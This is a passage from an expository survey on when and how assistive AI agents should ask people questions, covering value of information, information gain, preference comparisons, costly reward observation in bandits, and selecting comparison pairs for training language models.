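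The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the value of information differently, as the most that someone should pay for it. The two definitions agree here because the robot subtracts the cost from the reward. They can differ for people who dislike risk, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the gain in expected utility to compare information across decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

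A robot may have a limit on how many questions it can ask, rather than a penalty for each one. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) covers both cases. If the user will put up with three questions a day but doesn't mind those three, the robot should save them for the decisions where they help most, even if a fourth would also have helped.

### Answers that inform without helping

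People sometimes misread questions or press the wrong button. Suppose the user's answer is right 80% of the time, whichever address she wants. If she says "home", the robot's belief in "home" rises from 60% to 86%. If she says "office", that belief falls to 27% and the robot changes its destination. The robot now delivers correctly 80% of the time instead of 60%, so the answer is worth 0.2.

If she is right only 60% of the time, an answer of "office" lowers the robot's belief in "home" to 50%. Going home is then still as good as going to the office, so neither answer gives the robot a reason to change its plan, and the question has no value.

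| How often the answer is right | Belief in "home" after "home" | Belief in "home" after "office" | Value of information | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 93% | 14% | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 86% | 27% | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 78% | 39% | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 69% | 50% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows information gain, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about θ. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit for an even chance and 0.97 bits for a 60/40 split. An answer that is right 60% of the time therefore carries a little information, but not enough to act on.

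Ranking questions by information gain can therefore go wrong. Suppose the robot also has no idea whether the user prefers blue or green wrapping, and the shop stocks only brown. Asking about the wrapping would gain a full bit, slightly more than asking for the address, so a robot that maximised information gain would ask that first. Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If the parcel held urgent medicine and a correct delivery were worth 100, asking for the address would be worth 40 but would still gain only 0.97 bits.

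Information gain is still meaningful for some decision problems. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Entropy meets this definition. If an agent's only job is to state probabilities, and its reward is log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth, its expected reward is the negative of its belief's entropy. For that agent, the value of information equals information gain. The two can differ for a robot whose job is to deliver parcels.

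*Informational Substitutes* (2017) also holds that, curiosity aside, a signal's value comes from how someone can use it. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* prove that free evidence the agent may ignore raises expected reward if it could change the agent's choice.

### When a mistake can be undone

So far, a parcel at the wrong address has been a total loss. Often the user would just send the robot on to the right one. Let this correction cost d, and suppose she always notices the mistake and the second delivery is as good as a correct first one. Acting first then gives

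0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − d) = 1 − 0.4d.

Asking first at a cost of c gives 1 − c, so it is better only if c < 0.4d. If the two addresses are on the same street and d is 0.1, the question has to cost less than 0.04, a tenth of the limit when mistakes were final. Once d exceeds 1, correcting the mistake costs more than the delivery is worth, so the limit returns to 0.4.

The limit depends heavily on whether she notices mistakes. If she spots a wrong delivery only half the time, the limit for d = 0.1 rises from 0.04 to 0.22, because half of the mistakes are never fixed, even though they would be easy to fix. The limit rises further if mistakes do harm. If a parcel at the wrong address is worth −1 to her instead of 0, perhaps because it spoils a surprise party, and nobody can take it back, acting at once is worth only 0.2 and a correct answer adds 0.8.

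*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind in REVOIR, a method for choosing between acting and asking that also applies to language-model assistants. REVOIR values acting as the immediate reward plus the reward expected after a correction. It values asking as the reward expected if the agent acts straight after the answer, minus the cost of asking. A language model proposes several questions from a summary of the agent's current belief, and the agent considers the best one. If the delivery robot left out the later correction, it would value acting at 0.6 whatever the value of d, and would bother the user with questions about mistakes she could quickly fix.

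### Questions about a long course of action

Unlike the delivery robot, which makes one decision, an agent that acts over many steps has to know how an answer would improve everything it does afterwards. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) studies agents that use action queries, which ask an operator what she would do in a particular state, either the present one or one that may come up later. The agent knows how the world works but is unsure which of a set of reward functions is the operator's, and it updates its belief by inverse reinforcement learning.

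One of the two strategies compared uses the value of information. For each possible answer to a query, the agent works out its new best policy and how much better that policy is than the old one, judging both by the belief it would hold after that answer. It averages this gain over the answers and picks the query with the highest average. Since only the reward function is uncertain, the agent can score a policy once, using the average of the possible reward functions, instead of scoring it under each one.

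The alternative, Active Sampling, comes from earlier work by Lopes, Melo and Montesano. It queries the state where the agent is least certain what the operator would do. It took about 200 times less computation per query, but it doesn't account for whether the agent will ever reach that state or whether a mistake there would be serious.

The first test used a grid of 441 squares with two hidden regions, each of which could be a goal or a puddle. There were 2,500 possible reward functions, and a computed best policy stood in for the operator. Cohn and colleagues varied the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, and allowed up to five queries:

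| γ | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | The value-based strategy won throughout, and Active Sampling did about as well as random queries |
| 0.9 | The value-based strategy was ahead on the second to fourth queries |
| 0.99 | The gap narrowed, and Active Sampling was ahead on the fourth and fifth queries |
| 0.999 | The value-based strategy was ahead again |

With a discount factor of 0.2, only the squares near the start matter, so uncertainty about distant ones is harmless. Little was at stake in that test, where losses were below a thousandth of a unit. At 0.999, the agent spends so long at its final position that a few steps through a puddle hardly matter, so the value-based strategy focused on locating the goal. Active Sampling treated both regions alike, which put it at a disadvantage except at the intermediate discount factor.

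The second test was a simulated motorway with too many states for the agent to consider every query. When the agent had less than about three seconds to choose a question, Active Sampling did better because it could look through more candidates. With more time, the value-based strategy did better. A hybrid that used Active Sampling to shortlist queries, then picked the most valuable of those, matched or beat both at every time limit. The timings reflect the computers of 2011, but it still makes sense to shortlist by uncertainty, which takes little computation, and then choose by value, which picks better questions. Both tests used simulated operators and compared which question to ask without penalising the agent for asking.

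### Questions that pay off together

Cohn and colleagues proved their value-based strategy optimal for a single query but not for a series. It scores each query as if it were the last, which researchers call *myopic* or one-step reasoning. Over several queries, a less valuable first query can lead to a better set, which may be why Active Sampling did better at γ = 0.99.

One-step reasoning can also stop an agent from asking at all. An answer that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to the delivery robot on its own. But suppose the robot can get two such answers, with independent errors. If both are "office", its belief in "office" rises from 40% to 60% and it changes course. This happens 24% of the time and raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points, so the pair is worth 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048. Longer series are worth more:

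| Number of answers | Value of the whole set | Value after paying 0.01 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 0.226 | 0.026 |

A robot that looks one step ahead considers only the top row and never starts asking. The errors must be independent, though, and asking the same absent-minded person the same question ten times would probably produce the same mistake each time.

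*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes this failure in medical expert systems, which can stop gathering evidence even though a pair of tests would be worth its cost. It proposes making the one-step calculation first and, if no single test is worth its cost, ordering the tests and calculating the net value of successive groups. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) notes that a single "step" can also be a fixed number of measurements with no decision in between, which would let the robot evaluate ten answers together.

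The robot can save money by deciding after each answer whether to ask for another. If it can get up to two answers, it should stop when the first is "home", because the second could not change its plan. This lowers the average number of answers it needs from 2 to 1.48 without reducing accuracy.

Other questions are useful only in the right combination. Suppose the user will say only whether she wants the item at the same place as last time, and the shop's records show where that was. Last time was equally likely to have been either place, whatever she wants today. Her answer alone leaves the robot's belief at 60/40, and so does the record alone, but together they reveal the address and are worth 0.4. Economists call such signals complements. Two signals are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, as when the user and her assistant both know the address. Information gain is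 no better as a guide to this pair of complements, because each signal alone provides zero bits about the address.

Krause and Guestrin show how hard it is to evaluate every combination. They found efficient methods for choosing the best observations when the unknowns form a chain, each depending directly only on its neighbours, such as the temperature in a room from hour to hour. With slightly more complicated branching structures, the problem is NP^PP-complete, a class of problems that complexity theorists believe is much harder than the NP-complete ones. When a single hidden cause produces several independent clues, as the robot's address does with a batch of unreliable answers, even calculating the value of a given set of observations is #P-complete (at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle). The table was easy to calculate only because all the answers were equally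 reliable.

In some problems, looking one step ahead is enough. Suppose the user replies to only half of the robot's messages, but always gives the right address when she does, and each message costs 0.05. The next message is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the robot sends it. If she doesn't reply, the robot has learned nothing and faces the same choice again, so it keeps writing until she answers. On average it sends two messages and ends up with 0.9. A robot that had to fix the number of messages in advance could get at most 0.8. *Sequential Decisions* analyses a problem of this form and gives the general condition under which one-step stopping is optimal: once the next observation is not worth its cost, no later one will be, and the possible gains and losses are suitably bounded. The 60% answers break this condition from the start.

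### Paying to see the reward

The robot in an assistance game cannot observe its reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, studies an agent that chooses an action at every step and decides whether to observe the reward for a penalty of c. The agent receives the reward either way. The reward might be a patient's outcome, which takes an expensive test to measure, or a person's opinion of what the agent has just done.

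The simplest version is a *multi-armed bandit*, a choice repeated many times among K options, or arms, with unknown average rewards. A robot might make the user one of six kinds of coffee each morning and sometimes ask whether she liked it. Over n rounds, it tries to minimise its regret,

E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c · Qₜ) ],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the robot pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

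The robot's best plan is to ask questions for a while and then stop for good. If a question isn't worth asking today, it won't be worth asking tomorrow, because the robot will have learned nothing by skipping it and will have one day fewer to use the answer.

Working out when to stop is the hard part. If the user either likes a cup or doesn't, the robot can summarise what it knows about each recipe by counting likes and dislikes. Exact planning has to consider every combination of these counts. With K recipes and n rounds, there are on the order of n^(2K) combinations, or about 10⁴⁸ for six recipes and 10,000 rounds.

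Standard bandit methods don't help much. Some choose the arm with the highest plausible reward, while Thompson sampling draws a possible set of rewards at random from the agent's belief and picks the best arm in it. Both only choose which coffee to make, so they never give the robot a reason to ask a question. The robot also can't score each arm separately and compare the scores, because the choice between two arms can depend on a third. One-step value of information fails as it did with the 60% answers. After fifty ratings of each recipe, one more will hardly ever change which looks best, so a robot that looks one step ahead gives it almost no value and stops asking too soon.

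Deducting c each time the agent observes a reward also makes its worst-case regret grow faster, as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2) over n rounds. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 464 instead of 100. An ordinary bandit agent sees every reward it earns, so when two arms are nearly equal, it loses little by trying both to find out which is better. Here it loses c per observation, however close the arms are.

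Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of looks in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. It also estimates L, the total regret it can expect if it commits to the current favourite now. It pays for a look only if

c · m < α · L,

where α is a setting that makes it more or less willing to ask. This corrects the one-step mistake by pricing a whole change of mind. In simulations over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50, it never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it held up better when the cost changed. Two of those methods ignored the cost altogether.

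In problems with many states, an agent can save questions by planning its route. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning what that position is worth cannot improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues built a corridor that forks at the end, where only the last two squares are worth asking about. They tested two families of heuristic:

- Simulation: the agent imagines environments that fit its belief, tries out different numbers of queries per state in them, and adopts the number that does best.
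- Estimated value: the agent compares how well it would do with and without knowing the reward in a given state, then asks more often where the difference is larger, with fewer queries when they cost more.

The value estimates did better in the forked corridor because they led the agent to skip querying the unavoidable squares. In a plain chain of states with a reward at the far end, they led it to ask too many questions overall and too few at the beginning, and a simulation method outperformed them. Never asking did remarkably well in the chain when the penalty for each query was high. The environments were tiny and the researchers described the work as preliminary, so the results are better evidence of how the heuristics fail than of which one to use.

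### Asking later, or not at all

The bandit argument favours asking early, because each answer improves every later choice. It assumes that the agent faces the same choice every time and learns nothing unless it asks. In ordinary life, the agent may learn the answer without asking, or the question may stop mattering, which is a reason to wait.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares two ways of organising an agent. In reward learning, one module infers the person's preferences and another acts on its conclusion. In assistance, a single policy covers both learning and acting, and asking a question is one of the actions the agent can plan.

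Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot baking a pie for Alice. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the robot cannot reach her at the office. All three pies need the same crust. An assistive robot can make the crust, ask about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A robot that has to finish its questions before it acts must either guess the filling, with a one-in-three chance of being right if all three are equally likely, or wait until she comes home to start.

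A single policy that both learns and acts can also skip questions whose answers it is unlikely to need. Shah imagines a household robot that asks Alice when she likes dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three questions concern her reward function, so a module that only learns that function has reason to ask them. A robot that also plans its own actions can predict that Martians are unlikely to come, and ask the third question only if they do.

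Waiting to ask a question until its answer matters can turn an expected loss into an expected gain. Suppose a question costs 0.01 and has a 1% chance of mattering, in which case the answer would be worth 0.4. Asking now has an expected value of 0.01 × 0.4 − 0.01 = −0.006. Asking only if the need arises has an expected value of 0.01 × (0.4 − 0.01) = 0.0039.

If all communication in an assistance problem has to come before any action, the problem becomes equivalent to reward learning. An optimal assistive agent can therefore always copy the two-stage plan, and it does better only when mixing questions with actions is useful. A two-stage robot that went back to its questions after every step would close much of the gap, but it would then effectively be an assistive agent. The distinction is about how a system behaves, not how developers train it, and Shah notes that training on human feedback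 could produce either kind.

His argument is about ideal agents, and he says he does not address in the paper how to build them. Even in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues had to use approximate planning.

Waiting also depends on the person being available later. If the question in the last calculation had a 90% chance of mattering, asking today would give 0.35. Waiting would give 0.351 if the robot were certain to reach Alice when the need arose, but only 0.316 if it had a 90% chance of reaching her.

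## Which question to ask

An agent that has decided to ask must also choose its question. Much of the theory comes from robotics, where the robot usually asks for a comparison by showing a person two ways of doing a task and asking which she prefers. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons because people often struggle to demonstrate what they want, for example when controlling a many-jointed robot arm or performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre. People also find it hard to put a number on how much reward a movement deserves.

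### Learning from comparisons

The robot works in a loop:

1. It describes each candidate behaviour by a few *features*, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The reward function is usually a weighted sum of the features, and θ is the list of weights.
2. For each pair of behaviours A and B, and each possible θ, it predicts her answer. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(R(B; θ) − R(A; θ))). This is a coin toss when A and B are equally good and nearly certain when one is far better.
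3. It shows her one pair and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.
4. It uses the new belief to choose the next pair.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for plates, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Here θ is the user's ideal speed. Suppose the robot starts with every speed equally likely, and her reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from her ideal. The robot offers her 2.5 and 7.5, and she picks 2.5. Its belief that her ideal is below 5 rises from 50% to 93%. About half of its belief now lies below 2.5, so a good next question compares speeds on either side of 2.5. If the robot had offered 4.9 and 5.1 instead, and she had picked 4.9, its belief that her ideal is below 5 would have risen only to 55%.

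Finding the best series of comparisons is NP-hard in general, so robots usually choose one comparison at a time. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues chose each question by searching 500,000 ready-made pairs.

### Volume removal and its flaw

Sadigh and colleagues chose comparisons by a rule called *volume removal*. The robot's belief starts with a total weight, or volume, of 1. When the person gives an answer y, the multiplication in Bayes' rule shrinks the total to P(y), which is how likely the robot thought that answer was. The volume removed is this drop, before the robot rescales its belief. On average it equals

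Σ P(y) · (1 − P(y)) = 1 − Σ P(y)²,

where the sums run over the possible answers. With two answers, this reaches its maximum of ½ when the robot considers them equally likely. In the version in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the robot maximises the smaller of the two possible volumes, so that it removes a lot whichever answer she gives. That score peaks at the same point.

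Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how many questions their method needs. In simulated driving, the method found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose questions actively.

But Bıyık and colleagues proved that comparing a behaviour with an identical copy of itself gets the highest possible score. Whatever the person wants, she has a 50% chance of picking the first copy, so her answer halves the weight on every θ. This removes half the volume, but rescaling restores the robot's original belief exactly. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the method had worked in practice only because the search for a question tends to get stuck on some other pair.

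### Information gain

Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest information gain:

I(θ; answer) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)].

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the last section. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable her answer would be even to someone who knew θ. A good question is therefore one she can answer easily but whose answer the agent can't predict.

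For the plate-fetching robot, before it has asked anything, the two rules give these scores:

| Speeds to compare | Chance she picks the first | Expected volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Her own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 3 | 27% | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
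| 2.5 and 7.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The robot cannot predict how she will answer the first, second or last question, and volume removal rates all three as equally good. Volume removal also rates comparing 1 and 3 as the worst question, although the robot would learn far more from it than from comparing 4.9 and 5.1.

If she never made a mistake, comparing 2.5 with 7.5 and comparing 4.9 with 5.1 would each give the robot a full bit of information. The easier question's advantage comes entirely from the robot's model of her errors. A robot that sets β too high will therefore ask harder questions, and it will also treat her answers as stronger evidence than they are.

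Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching with a robot arm. They used 100 random reward functions. Information gain learned faster on every task, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes. The ranges in this table cover the averages for the four tasks:

| Average number of answers | Volume removal | Information gain |
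|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, when users had to choose one option | 5.1–6.0 | 2.8–3.5 |
| Wrong answers, when users could also say "about equal" | 2.0–2.8 | 1.1–1.7 |
| "About equal" answers | 10.7–11.4 | 6.3–9.1 |

Random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. Much of the difference in the table therefore seems to come from volume removal selecting behaviours that are hard to choose between. The "about equal" option helped volume removal in particular, because identical behaviours no longer get the top score when the person can call them equal.

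The same researchers then tested real people, 15 on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each rule, and rated how easy each one was. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several questions in which they could not tell the options apart. After the two simulated tasks, people also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain. The groups were small. Participants had also ranked the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, which may have made learning easier than it would be in a home.

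An agent can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty from each question's score and stops when every score is negative. The designer has to express the penalty in bits, which is awkward when it stands for someone's time. Bıyık and colleagues prove this rule optimal, but their proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance. An agent that picks its second question after hearing the first answer can sometimes do better by continuing to ask when the rule would have it stop.

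### Other kinds of question

A comparison of two behaviours can never give more than one bit, because it has only two answers. Other forms can give more, but they tend to ask more of the person:

| Form of query | Example | Most it can reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Was that fast enough?" | 1 bit for yes or no | She may not know what standard to apply |
| Comparison | "This route or that one?" | 1 bit | The options may be too similar |
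| Choice among K behaviours | "Which of these eight?" | log₂ K bits, so 3 bits for eight | She has to inspect every option |
| Feature question | "Why did you prefer it?" | depends on how many reasons she can give | She has to know her reasons |
| Demonstration | "Show me how you'd do it" | no fixed limit | She may lack the skill |
| Choice among reward functions | "Which of these scoring rules should I use?" | log₂ K bits | She has to foresee what each rule leads to |

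Feature questions help when two behaviours differ in several ways. Suppose a robot is carrying a woman's coffee, and she prefers a slow route that avoids her laptop to a fast one that passes over it. Her choice doesn't show whether she likes slow robots or is worried about the laptop, but asking her which feature mattered would tell the robot.

Demonstrations work best at the start. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) recommends adding them to the robot's belief before it begins choosing comparisons. A demonstration that she gives without regard to the robot's questions carries the same evidence whenever it arrives, while the robot can aim its comparisons at whatever the demonstration left open. (A person who chooses her demonstrations in order to teach is a different case, which a later section covers.)

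*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) explains the last and least familiar row of the table with the example of Alice, who is building an assistant to book flights. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the assistant to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one, and it books one on the next trip.

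An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward function as evidence only about what she wants in the examples she had seen. This leaves the assistant rightly unsure about overnight flights but gives it no way to find out whether she minds them. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops but weigh price and overnight travel differently. One would book an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. Neither is as good as the $7 flight she already has, but she picks the function that books the $8 flight, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

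Comparing second-best options can provide information beyond which option is best. Any one of five reward functions could be the best, but there are 120 ways to rank all five, and comparing them in pairs can reveal the whole ranking.

Choosing between two reward functions can be hard when they differ in many ways. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also let Alice set the weight of just one or a few features, perhaps with a slider, while the assistant fixes the rest. With nine settings for one feature, her answer can give the assistant up to 3.2 bits of information. They cite a study by Basu, Singhal and Dragan as evidence that asking about a few features at a time can make learning more efficient.

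They tested the method over 20 questions in two settings, one with 100 flights described by 20 features and one with a grid of hot and cold objects. With random questions, small sets of reward functions led to better choices in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. The agent learned more from larger sets at first. Choosing questions by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random, especially later, when a random question was unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remained. Building a question one option at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions.

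All of these users were simulated, and they answered questions with many options as reliably as questions with two. Real people probably would not, so the results are better evidence of what the questions could reveal than of which ones to ask a person.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

Information gain also increases when the agent learns about parts of θ that will never affect its decisions, as with the delivery robot's question about wrapping paper. The value of information excludes such learning, but calculating it can require the agent to find its best plan for every reward function it considers possible.

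Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose something in between. The designer chooses a measure f of how similarly two reward functions behave, for example whether they rank a set of behaviours in the same order. For each candidate question, the agent considers the belief it would hold after each possible answer and draws two reward functions, θ and θ′, from that belief. It asks the question that makes the expected similarity highest:

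E_answer[ E_θ,θ′( f(R_θ, R_θ′) | answer ) ].

If all the reward functions that still seem plausible rank the behaviours the same way, the agent gains nothing by asking more questions, however unsure it is about θ. Information gain is a special case in which the score is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to θ.

This matters most when the agent learns in one place and works in another. In one test, Ellis and colleagues had a simulated robot learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, asking its questions with one model of arm and using the answers with another. In a second test, the agent learned what counts as good writing from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health, then judged comments on a philosophy forum. A third used made-up data with 15 features, most of which had a different distribution in the second setting. The new rule beat information gain in all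 three tests, by up to 85%.

In the Reddit test, the agent ranked comments better when it chose questions to help it predict people's answers than when it chose questions to help it rank comments, possibly because it chose only one question at a time. The answers came from a Boltzmann model tuned to be right about 95% of the time, so the test did not cover people who were confused about philosophy.

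Ellis and colleagues also report that choosing questions one at a time by information gain has no known guarantee of coming close to the best series of questions. Bıyık and colleagues claimed such a guarantee in 2019 but later withdrew the claim and noted that none was known.

### When answers mislead

All these rules use earlier answers to choose the next question. If those answers were wrong or no longer hold, the agent asks worse questions and draws worse conclusions. Random questions at least do not depend on earlier answers.

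Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined this for moral judgements, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They cite a study by Boerstler and colleagues in which people made 60 such choices a day for ten days. Six of the choices were repeated every day, and on some of these, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time. They were less consistent on the choices they found harder. For many participants, the importance of features such as years of waiting also shifted from day to day.

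Keswani and colleagues simulated people with several such problems. They compared random questions with two active methods, one that used information gain and one that asked about the cases closest to the boundary between its predicted answers. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons, and the agent assumed that she judged patients by a weighted sum of features. The results for information gain were:

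| Problem | Example | Information gain against random questions |
|---|---|---|
| She simplifies | After some answers, she looks only at the years of life a patient would gain | Ahead within about 10 more comparisons with 5 features and an early change; level or behind with 10 features and a later change |
| She changes her mind completely | She adopts a different moral principle | Ahead within 20 more comparisons with 5 features; level or behind with 10 |
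| She uses a different kind of rule | She cares whether a patient is over 50, but not about exact age | Slightly ahead with many features; level or behind with few |
| She uses facts the agent lacks | She considers something missing from the patient's profile | The lead shrinks as more facts are missing |
| She errs when options are close | She hesitates between two similar patients | Ahead after as few as 20 comparisons |
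| Her weights vary with every question | Waiting time matters more to her in one case than in the next | About level, unless the variation is small |

The first row describes something like fatigue, since people may simplify to save effort. An agent that keeps asking questions may therefore cause the change that makes the person's earlier answers out of date. Information gain worked well despite errors on close calls, the kind of error the Boltzmann model also describes. It did much worse when the person's weights varied, probably because the method treats her answers as evidence about a single fixed θ.

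An agent can also become confident in a wrong answer. In one test by Mindermann and colleagues, the true reward function included interactions between features, but the agent assumed it was a weighted sum of them. Its uncertainty fell as it asked more questions, yet it still made poor choices in new situations. Low uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to stop asking unless the agent also has an independent check. It could set aside a few random comparisons and test whether it predicts the person's answers, or repeat an old question to see whether the answer has changed.

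When several people answer, the agent also has to choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method's statistics, describes models that give each annotator their own β. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, one reply from an annotator who is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, more than four replies from one who is right 70% of the time. But the most consistent annotator may not share everyone else's preferences, so asking only that person could produce a precise estimate of the wrong θ.

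### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers who tune language models face the same problem on a larger scale. A model can cheaply write dozens of responses to a prompt, but paying people to judge which are better is expensive, so several recent methods try to send annotators only the most useful pairs of responses.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, analyse this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. They prove that after n comparisons, the model's shortfall from the best achievable is roughly proportional to

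tr(I · Σ⁻¹) / n.

The matrix Σ measures how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each direction in which the model's parameters could be wrong. The matrix I measures how much an error in each direction would change the model's responses. Han and colleagues use a generalised inverse where Σ has no ordinary one. The best set of comparisons makes the trace, tr, as small as possible by concentrating on the errors that would change the responses most. This resembles the correction that Ellis and colleagues made to information gain. The exact calculation requires knowing the best parameters, so Han and colleagues use the model's parameters before training instead, which works if the two are close.

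On artificial data, their method left a shortfall 4–44% smaller than one earlier selection method did and 58–61% smaller than another. They also tested it on two small language models, comparing training on selected pairs with training on an arbitrary set. With GPT-2-large, trained to write positive film reviews from 175 comparisons, selected pairs gave a better balance between positive reviews and staying close to the original model. With Pythia-2.8B, trained on half or more of a set of 160,800 comparisons about helpful and harmless answers, an AI judge preferred the model trained on selected pairs at every setting reported.

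Larger reductions in labeling have come from systems that choose comparisons during training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat fixed methods of collecting data with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, trained Gemma models with fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The paper extrapolates to a thousandfold advantage at a million labels. Its system also updated the model continually as labels arrived and adjusted the reward signal, so choosing better questions accounts for only part of the tenfold gain.

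Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of choosing which response pairs to label in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, drawing new pairs from each model's own responses as it learned. They compared picking pairs at random with picking them actively, using the same number of labels from AI judges. Active selection did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a capable model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough to train it well on random pairs.

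Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When that model was trained to avoid harmful answers, random selection sometimes made its general abilities collapse. With two of the judges, its accuracy on standard tests fell by about 10 and 12 percentage points on average, though results varied widely between runs. Its accuracy hardly changed with active selection. Models with stronger general abilities showed much smaller differences between the two methods.

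This result is stronger evidence against one selection rule than against choosing questions in general. The rule first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap between the model's implicit rewards for the two responses. A large gap means that the model already confidently predicts which response will win. Asking about such a pair usually yields little information, because the first term of the information-gain formula is small.

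Researchers disagree about whether to choose pairs with a large gap in quality. Melikidze and colleagues also prefer a large predicted gap, because recent results suggest that such pairs give a good signal for fine-tuning. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps. It filters comparisons that people have already labelled, whereas Melikidze and colleagues choose which pairs to label, so both approaches can be right. A pair can be a clear training example but add little information about what people want.

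The time and money needed to get a label also affect which method makes sense. Taking 20 times as long to choose a pair makes little sense when an AI judge can label the pair almost at once. It may be worthwhile when a doctor has to provide the label, as long as the slower selection reduces the number of labels needed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on that number, which depends on how hard the problem is, and a simpler rule that picks uncertain pairs one at a time.

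## Learning by acting, proposing and being corrected

An agent can learn what a person wants by starting to act and seeing whether she objects. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks it 70% likely that the person wants tea and 30% likely that she wants coffee. While she is watching, it slowly reaches for the kettle. If she wanted tea, she would let it carry on, and if she wanted coffee, she would object 80% of the time. If she says nothing, the robot's belief in tea rises to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20), or about 92%. Had she been out of the room, she could not have objected, so the robot's belief should have stayed at 70%.

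Reaching for the kettle in front of her is an *informative action*, a step in the task that the agent chooses partly because the person's reaction will reveal what she wants. Unlike a spoken question, it changes the state of the task, and she may not realise that her reaction counts as an answer. In ordinary trial and error, the agent sees a reward after each attempt, but here it has to infer the reward from what she does next. Some of these actions will be wrong, so they suit tasks where mistakes are easy to correct.

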